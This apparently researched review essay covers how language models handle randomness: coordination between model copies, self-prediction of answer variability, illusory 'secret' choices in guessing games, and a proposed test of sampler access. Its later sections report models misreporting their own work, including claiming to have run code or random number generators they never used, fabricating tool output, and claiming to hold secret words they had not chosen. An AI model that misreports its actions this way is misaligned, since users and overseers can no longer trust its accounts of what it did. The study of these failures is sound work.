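The habits that make models poor at random choice become useful when copies of a model have to give the same answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had previously put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched especially well because their answers varied less.

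Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors with no identifying labels can't reliably take on different roles without randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) applies this result to teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which are not language models. In the paper's simplest game, two identical agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Other training methods succeeded about half the time.

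Patil and colleagues instead had each agent draw a random number and share it with the other. Each agent could then take a role according to how its number ranked. The pair succeeded every time, whereas agents that flip coins privately can succeed at most half the time. The ranking also mattered in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, where agents with unstructured noise in its place won no matches.

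The agents need randomness here only because nothing else distinguishes them. A program that runs several copies of a language model can remove this need by giving each copy a different number or role in its prompt.

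## Do models know that asking again could give a different answer?

A model that has to choose differently from a copy of itself would benefit from knowing how often the two give the same answer. This kind of knowledge comes in three forms, and a model can have one without the others.

The most basic thing a model can know about this is that language models' answers come from random sampling, so asking the same question again can give a different answer. Many public texts explain this, so a model can learn it just as it learns the boiling point of water. Asking the model is enough to test whether it knows this. But a correct explanation of sampling doesn't show that the model can tell which of its own answers would change.

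To know whether asking a particular question again could give a different answer, a model needs self-prediction, an estimate of how much its answers to that question vary. Even if the estimate matches the variation across independent calls, that isn't enough to show self-knowledge, so the test also needs another predictor, such as a second model with the same information. If the other predictor does equally well, the first model may be relying on general knowledge about the question or about language models.

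Finally, a model could act on its prediction of how much its answers would vary. It might warn a user that its answer is unstable, or use a random number generator when it expects its own picks to be lopsided. Evidence for this would have to show that the model's actions change with its predictions from question to question.

### The right prediction depends on the question

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 models the materials from 258 published psychology experiments, with ten runs per item. They also compared the spread of some models' repeated answers at temperature 1 with the spread among human participants. GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%.

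A model's answers can be consistent on one question and vary widely on another. In one experiment, a hidden program outputs 15, 39 and 35, and participants judge whether 41 is likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes in all ten runs, though only 18% of people did. In another, pirates walk past a treasure map without picking it up, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how much the pirates already knew. Gemini answered 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others. If Gemini could predict how much its answers vary, it would expect to give the same answer again on the first question and might expect to give a very different one on the second.

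For some questions, a model would be right to predict that asking again will give the same answer. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B rate people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". They ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. All 2,400 ratings for the "only" sentences were 5 out of 5, whereas human raters averaged 4.31.

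It also matters whether the question is repeated in the same words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, asked four models 402 questions in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. Rewording changed correctness more often than resampling did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For example, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

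If Qwen3 8B always predicted that asking again would change whether its answer was correct, it would therefore be wrong about 93% of the time on those questions. The answer itself changes more often than its correctness, because two wrong answers can also differ from each other. Always predicting no change in correctness would sometimes be wrong too, even at temperature 0, where repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Faghih and colleagues attribute those differences to the systems that run the models.

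Studies of confidence usually measure how likely an answer is to be correct, not how likely the model is to repeat it. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight samples out of ten. The model's confidence that it would repeat that answer should be about 80%, but its confidence that the answer is correct should be zero.

### Scoring a description of one's own answers

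In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Apple researchers Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) introduce SelfReflect, a score that tests whether a model can describe the spread of its own answers in words. Their example is a model that usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes names Toulouse or Marseille. A good summary would mention all three cities and make clear that Paris is the most likely answer.

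The score comes from a fill-in-the-blank task:

1. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question from the model under test.
2. They sample another 50 answers and hide one word at a time in each.
3. A second model, the judge, estimates the probabilities for the hidden word after reading the model's summary.
4. The judge makes the same estimate after reading the first 50 answers instead.
5. The researchers measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities and average it over hidden words, answers and questions.

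Suppose the hidden word is the city in "The main city of France is Paris." If the judge reads a summary that mentions only Paris, it will put almost all its probability on that word. If it reads 50 answers that include Toulouse and Marseille, it will leave some probability for them. The difference between these two predictions gives the summary a higher, and therefore worse, score. Adding a city the model never names also makes the score worse.

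Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score on summaries of known quality. For 94.2% of questions, it ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities. It was less sensitive to relative odds, ranking a summary that indicated which answer was most likely above one that only joined the answers with "or" 74.4% of the time.

### What 20 models did unaided

The researchers then tested 20 models on 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets. The baseline was the model's ordinary answer at temperature 0, which mentions no alternatives. They compared it with a summary of the possible answers, which the model wrote either directly or after reasoning. They also sampled 10 or 20 answers from the model, put them in its prompt and asked it to summarize them.

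The table gives scores in thousandths for five of the models. The second column is the share of questions on which the model always gave the same answer.

| Model | Always the same answer | Ordinary answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
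| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

No model's unaided summary beat its ordinary answer by more than two thousandths, and most were worse. They were worse for all four of the 20 models that were trained to reason at length before answering.

An ordinary answer is hard to beat because it is already a perfect summary when a model always says the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues found that on 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summary after reasoning offered several answers even though its samples all agreed. The samples agreed on about half of the questions, so the model invented alternatives in most of those cases. On 46% of questions, the samples disagreed but the ordinary answer did not show it.

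With their extra alternatives, the summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer to 74.1% of questions from one set, compared with 71.3% for ordinary answers. The models could list answers that might be right, but those lists didn't match what the models would say if asked again. The prompt may partly explain this mismatch, since a request for "possible answers" doesn't clearly ask a model to predict what it would say.

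### Why reading samples is a different skill

Summaries of 20 samples scored 4 to 14 thousandths higher than the ordinary answer for 19 of the 20 models. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. People who summarized samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model itself scored 88 on the same questions.

With samples in its prompt, a model can count how often each city appears. The human summarizers did this about as well without access to the network, and the same method would work on answers from another source. This shows that models can infer a distribution from examples. Self-knowledge would let a model describe the spread of its answers before it saw any.

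Training a model to report how much its answers vary, without sampling them first, can be hard. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten sampled answers to each question. The model tended to get a question right in all ten samples or in none. Nearly all of the training examples had a high confidence, so the best strategy was to state 95% for every question.

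### Does a model predict itself better than others do?

A model could predict its own behaviour accurately without self-knowledge, so several teams have compared its predictions with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. In an early test, *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which the paper took as evidence that it could use information about itself that the records didn't contain. The model struggled to predict behaviour that depended on a long output, such as a story.

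Similarity is a simpler explanation for such an advantage, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found no advantage beyond what similarity would predict. The paper itself concludes that models do predict themselves better, because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing.

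Other results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them to predict themselves. Its four tasks included predicting a particular word of an answer before writing it. On average, models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021). By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments tracked their own sentence probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

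In one task, Naphade and colleagues came close to asking models how much their answers vary. They gave a model an ethical dilemma with two options and averaged its choices over ten runs with written reasoning. They then asked the model, without reasoning, to predict its eventual choice and, separately, to choose immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made with reasoning than its immediate answers were.

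The measure they used leaves room for doubt, though. KL divergence heavily penalizes a forecast that gives a low probability to something that happens fairly often:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose a model picks option A in seven out of ten runs where it reasons before answering. If the model puts 99% on A when answering immediately, it scores about 0.78, where 0 is perfect. A 50/50 forecast scores about 0.08, even though it contains no information about the model. A prompt could therefore produce much of the improvement merely by making the model less certain.

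### Predictions about AI models in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a wider set of rival predictors and found that a model has almost no advantage in predicting its own behavior. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, measured separately for each school subject. They then asked for predictions of these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

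| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its past results | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
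| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Information about the test improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself didn't. A model given its own record used it less well than an outside model did, which fits the view that reading one's own samples is ordinary inference. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, and found that the predictions fitted the model that made them only slightly better than they fitted the others (0.27 compared with 0.25).

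The one clear effect of the wording "you" was on harmful behaviours, where models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. More advanced models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some of its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict, so the trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

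These rates don't measure how much a model's answer varies between calls. A model that gives in to 30% of objections might always give in on three questions out of ten and never on the rest, or it might give in 30% of the time on every question. Asking again would often change the answer only in the second case, but a correct prediction of 30% would be consistent with either.

### Asking about resampling directly

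Few researchers have directly asked models what repeated calls would return. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes such a question among nine kinds of self-prediction. In one example, the task was to write a function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the probability that its code would call any of the built-in functions on a list if it wrote the code "multiple times with resampling".

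Claude answered 0.92 because it expected to use the function `max()`. It used `max()` in one of five samples and tracked the maximum by hand in the other four. Five samples are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but if it were 92%, a result this low would occur only about once in 5,000 sets of five. Claude's explanation mentioned tracking the maximum by hand but dismissed it as less common. It had described how programmers usually write such code, which didn't match how it usually wrote the code itself.

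A second example shows how a yes-or-no question can hide variation. In a word problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound too low, and asked three models whether the note would change their answer. All three said no, but GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

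Claude Opus 4.7 switched in three of ten. The benchmark counts its "no" as correct, because its most common answer stayed at 623. But a user who asked twice would have got two different answers about 42% of the time, if the true rate was 30%:

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Zeng and colleagues score each model on the whole benchmark against a simple rule, such as always predicting the model's average rate. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

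However, this ranking is weak evidence of whether models can predict the spread of their answers. To save money, the researchers collected only one answer per prompt for the ranking, requesting a temperature of 0. A feature is either present or absent in a single answer, so the "rate" the model had to predict was always 0 or 1. The examples with five or ten samples test the spread more directly, but Zeng and colleagues chose them to illustrate failures.

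They also trained three small models to predict themselves, which raised the models' scores. As in the earlier studies, they checked whether the improvement depended on the model predicting itself. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, although one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself.

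The question about resampling also reveals the general fact that answers can vary. A model that answers it well might never consider that possibility unless someone raised it.

### Acting on the prediction

There is even less evidence that models use such predictions, because none of these studies tests whether a model behaves differently when it expects its answers to vary. Foster's experiment with an optional random number tool offers an indirect clue. Gemma 4 nearly always used the tool in the symmetrical game but rarely used it when it could try for a large prize, even though it was highly predictable in both situations without the tool.

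If Gemma 4 had used the tool to make its choices less predictable, it should have needed the tool about equally in both games. Instead, it seems to have used the tool more when the game looked more like a coin flip. Gemma 4 may still have correctly predicted that it would always go for the large prize, without treating that as a reason to randomize. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to ask the model how predictable its choice would be before offering it the tool.

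## What do the failures reveal about access to the sampling process?

A language model can't see its own sampler, but its biased coin flips don't prove this. A model could produce a fair flip without seeing the draw, and the logit measurements showed that the error in a biased flip is usually already in the model's probabilities before sampling.

A coin can also fail for reasons outside the network. In one of Simmons's examples, a network flips a fair coin by giving "H" and "T" 50% each, but it fails the test because the experimenter counts only "Heads" and "Tails".

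Accurate coin flips can't show that a model knows its outputs are random, either. A table listing 50% for heads and 50% for tails would also flip a fair coin if it were connected to a sampler. The training methods described earlier push a model's probabilities towards a target without requiring the model to represent its own sampler, though a trained model may have learned something about sampling along the way.

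### What a model can observe

The network receives only the chosen token, not the random number used to draw it, and the text doesn't record how the token was chosen. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) used a coin outside the model to choose "Yes" or "No" as the answer to questions about an equipment log. About 53% of the answers were false, although the model's probabilities favoured the true answer in most cases. Someone reading only the transcript would think the model had got the log wrong.

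Sampler settings are different because they leave traces in the text. Even if nobody writes the temperature there, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose a text contains 100 places where the network gave one token 70% and another 30%. The less likely token should appear about 30 times at T = 1 and about 16 times at T = 0.5. A single choice shifts the odds between the two settings by less than a factor of two, but if the less likely token appears 30 times in the 100 places, the odds favour T = 1 by more than 700 to one, assuming both settings were equally likely to begin with.

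A model could therefore, in principle, estimate its temperature from a long passage it had written. It would infer this from the text, and an outside reader with the same list of probabilities could do the same.

### When does a silent choice happen?

If a model can observe only text, a choice it hasn't written down may not exist yet. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A user asks a chatbot to pick a move without revealing it, and the chatbot replies that it has chosen. If it has, its probabilities for the next answer should be concentrated on one move. The paper adds that the choice must not follow automatically from the conversation, since otherwise a permanent preference for rock would count as a choice.

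Shkolnikov ran a similar experiment on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model was given ten options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov wrote that reply into the transcript, so every run had the same text. When later asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread over all ten.

The choice behind that spread happened when the sampler drew the final answer, because nothing differed between the runs before then. Different hidden choices therefore can't explain the spread. Small numerical differences between runs can't explain it either, because Shkolnikov asked each question from a saved copy of the network's state.

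The models stayed consistent with a secret choice when it was written in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it. When Shkolnikov let the sampler draw a choice and added it to the conversation, the models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time. Their explanations also matched whichever option the sampler had drawn, so a model can give a reason that didn't cause its choice.

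### Could the choice be hidden inside the network?

A network computes many internal values, called activations, for each token, and later steps can use them. Shkolnikov accepts that activations can hold information the model hasn't written, and cites research that recovers knowledge from them. The model might store a silent choice there too.

But the network computes its activations from the text, so identical texts give identical activations. These could hold a choice that is the same in every run, such as a permanent preference for 7, but not 3 in one run and 8 in another. The objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that models never settle on an answer before writing it, but it can't explain why answers vary after identical text. To find a fixed hidden choice, an experimenter would have to read it from the activations before asking the question.

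In ordinary conversations, a model's hidden choice has slightly more opportunity to vary between runs. If the model words its own acknowledgement, it might write "Got it" in one run and "Okay, I've picked one" in another, and the choice could in principle depend on that wording.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about a game in which the host thinks of a word and shows the player where each guessed letter appears in it. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses A. The right reply is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle". A model that receives only the conversation has the same text in both cases, so its reply probabilities are also the same, and it can't reliably give the right reply for both words.

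This rules out a secret that varies from game to game while the text stays the same, but not a model that always plays with "planet", because that model could work out every reply from the text.

Baldelli and colleagues then had four models host 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates that fitted the clues. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other four. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they received only the visible conversation, and in 82% to 98% when they also received their own earlier reasoning, where they could write the word down.

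Many chat systems discard that reasoning between turns, so a model can make a real choice and then lose it. In a demonstration with the Gemini app, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned from "JUNGLE" instead and answered no.

### Twenty Questions without an object

*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) presents a ten-question version of Twenty Questions designed to teach physics students about this effect. The prompt told the model that it was thinking of an object, but didn't name one. Students could repeat an earlier question with exactly the same conversation before it.

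In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered that the object was man-made, and the next question was whether it was relatively small. Over 16 repeats of that question, the model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The original game continued from a yes and ended with a lamp. When the user continued from a no, the model answered that the object transported people and had four wheels, and the game ended with a car.

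The 14-to-2 split isn't conclusive by itself, because "relatively small" is vague and a person thinking of a lamp might answer either way. The two endings are better evidence, since no single object fits both sets of answers. But this was a teaching demonstration with one model, so it doesn't show how often games split like this.

Tufino reports that teachers who saw the game often asked how the model picks an object at the beginning, which presupposes that it picks one. Tufino compares the game to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the answers gradually create one.

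### Questioning a model about its secret number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions to test models' silent choices. They asked a model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it, and a scripted reply confirmed that it had. They then asked whether the number was 1, and in separate conversations whether it was 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

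An honest player with one number in mind would answer yes to exactly one of these ten questions. The ten rates of answering yes must therefore add up to 1, even if the player strongly prefers some numbers:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always answered no when asked whether they had thought of a given number. When models did answer yes, the number was most often 7.

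The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, which is close to 1 but probably by coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Even a total of 1 wouldn't prove that the model had chosen a number, because a model that answered yes to every question 10% of the time, without choosing one, would also score 1.

A total can be near zero because any one guess is probably wrong, so a model that always gives the likelier answer will always answer no. This resembles the step Yang and Zhang found.

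Huang and colleagues' second test gives weaker evidence. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o not having stored an object. But it still contradicted itself in 158 games when they told it the object at every step, and in 145 when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. Most of the contradictions therefore seem to have another cause.

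In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's reported choice changed in about 43% of turns, even at temperature 0.

Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov replies that the model may not have had such beliefs. Each new question changes the text, so the most likely number can change even without random sampling. In Shkolnikov's version of the test, similar drift appeared when no choice had been set and almost disappeared when the prompt stated one. This result supports Shkolnikov's interpretation, although the experiment used different models.

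These experiments bear on self-knowledge because a model that claims to have thought of a number often hasn't made that random choice yet. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. All three models played along, and GPT-5.1 wrote that it was thinking of a secret word.

The researchers then asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation and invited the models to admit that they didn't have one, which all three eventually did. The models could describe their situation correctly when prompted, but they hadn't used that knowledge when they agreed to play. The question was also leading, so the admissions are weak evidence of what the models knew beforehand.

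### Claims to have used a random number generator

Models also misreport how they made a choice. Forum users have described chats in which a model flipped a coin without any tools and then claimed to have used a random number generator. These anecdotes can't show how common such claims are.

Coronado-Blázquez's study of random numbers is more systematic. In over 60% of the responses examined, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning proposed using a Python function to get a random number. The model couldn't run code, yet in many cases it claimed to have run the function and obtained a result, which it sometimes gave as its answer. In about 30% of responses, it tried to use personal information such as its birthday or phone number. In about 60%, it resorted to instinct at some point, often citing well-known choices such as 42 or 73.

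The one response that Coronado-Blázquez reproduces in full mentions more than 30 candidate numbers. In its reasoning, the model considers using a spinner, the current time, a phone number and the page number of a book. It suggests 43 as the number of letters in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which actually has 35 letters, or 43 characters with spaces. Later it gets 43 again by adding 17 and 26, and says that both numbers came up earlier, although 26 had not. It finally settles on 43.

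Every source of randomness described in that response was fictional. The only real randomness came from sampling the words, and the reasoning contains no reference to sampling.

About half of DeepSeek-R1's responses came closer to a workable method. They stated that a language model can easily produce random text, and proposed turning a random word into a number. This proposal resembles the string methods that work for some models. But DeepSeek-R1 could have learned from public text that language models produce random words, so the proposal doesn't show that the model had observed its own sampling.

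Another model in the study, Phi-4, sometimes added a note to its answer. According to one note, an AI model can't generate random numbers and the answer was a placeholder. According to another, the number was random and would be different each time. The notes contradict each other, and the second is a poor prediction of the model's behavior, since Phi-4 was one of three models that returned 7 in about 80% of calls for a number from 1 to 10.

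Models make similar false claims about other tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chat logs in which models presented invented output as the result of running code. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured how often 13 models fabricated tool use in runs that ended with a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model.

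The test software was partly responsible for the failures. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model wrote a request for a tool and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained the result that the model predicted.

The same thing could happen with a random number generator. A model might write the command to run one and then make up a plausible result, which for many models would be 7 or 42. Neither study counted false claims about random numbers, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary chats.

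When a model claims to have used a random number generator, the claim is also true in one sense, because the sampler normally uses one. But the model could make the same claim at a temperature of 0, when it would be false because the sampler doesn't draw at random. Nothing in the model's input would reveal the difference.

### A test for access

A model's report about how its reply was sampled would be evidence of access if the report changed with the sampling process even when the text gave no clue to the change. To test this, an experimenter could give a model the same prompt many times, sampling the reply at random in half of the conversations and always taking the most likely token in the other half. The experimenter would keep only the conversations with identical replies, then ask the model which method had produced its reply.

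The sampler must use the same settings for that final question in both groups. Suppose the model always gives "random" a probability of 70% and "not random" 30%. It will answer "random" 70% of the time at T = 1 and every time at T = 0. If the experimenter did not reset the temperature, the model's reports would change with the temperature even though the model had no information about it.

Keeping only identical replies also matters, because otherwise a model could infer from unlikely words that the sampler had drawn them at random. That would be a useful skill, but it wouldn't show that the model had access to the sampling process.

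With both controls in place, an ordinary language model has to fail because both groups contain the same text. The network gives the same probabilities for its answer in each group, so any difference between the groups' answers is due to chance. To pass, the network would need information about the draw from another source. Engineers could provide it by feeding each random number back into the network along with the token it selected. If "Heads" covered the range from 0 to 0.70 and the number was 0.69, a model trained to use that input could report that the coin had almost come up tails.
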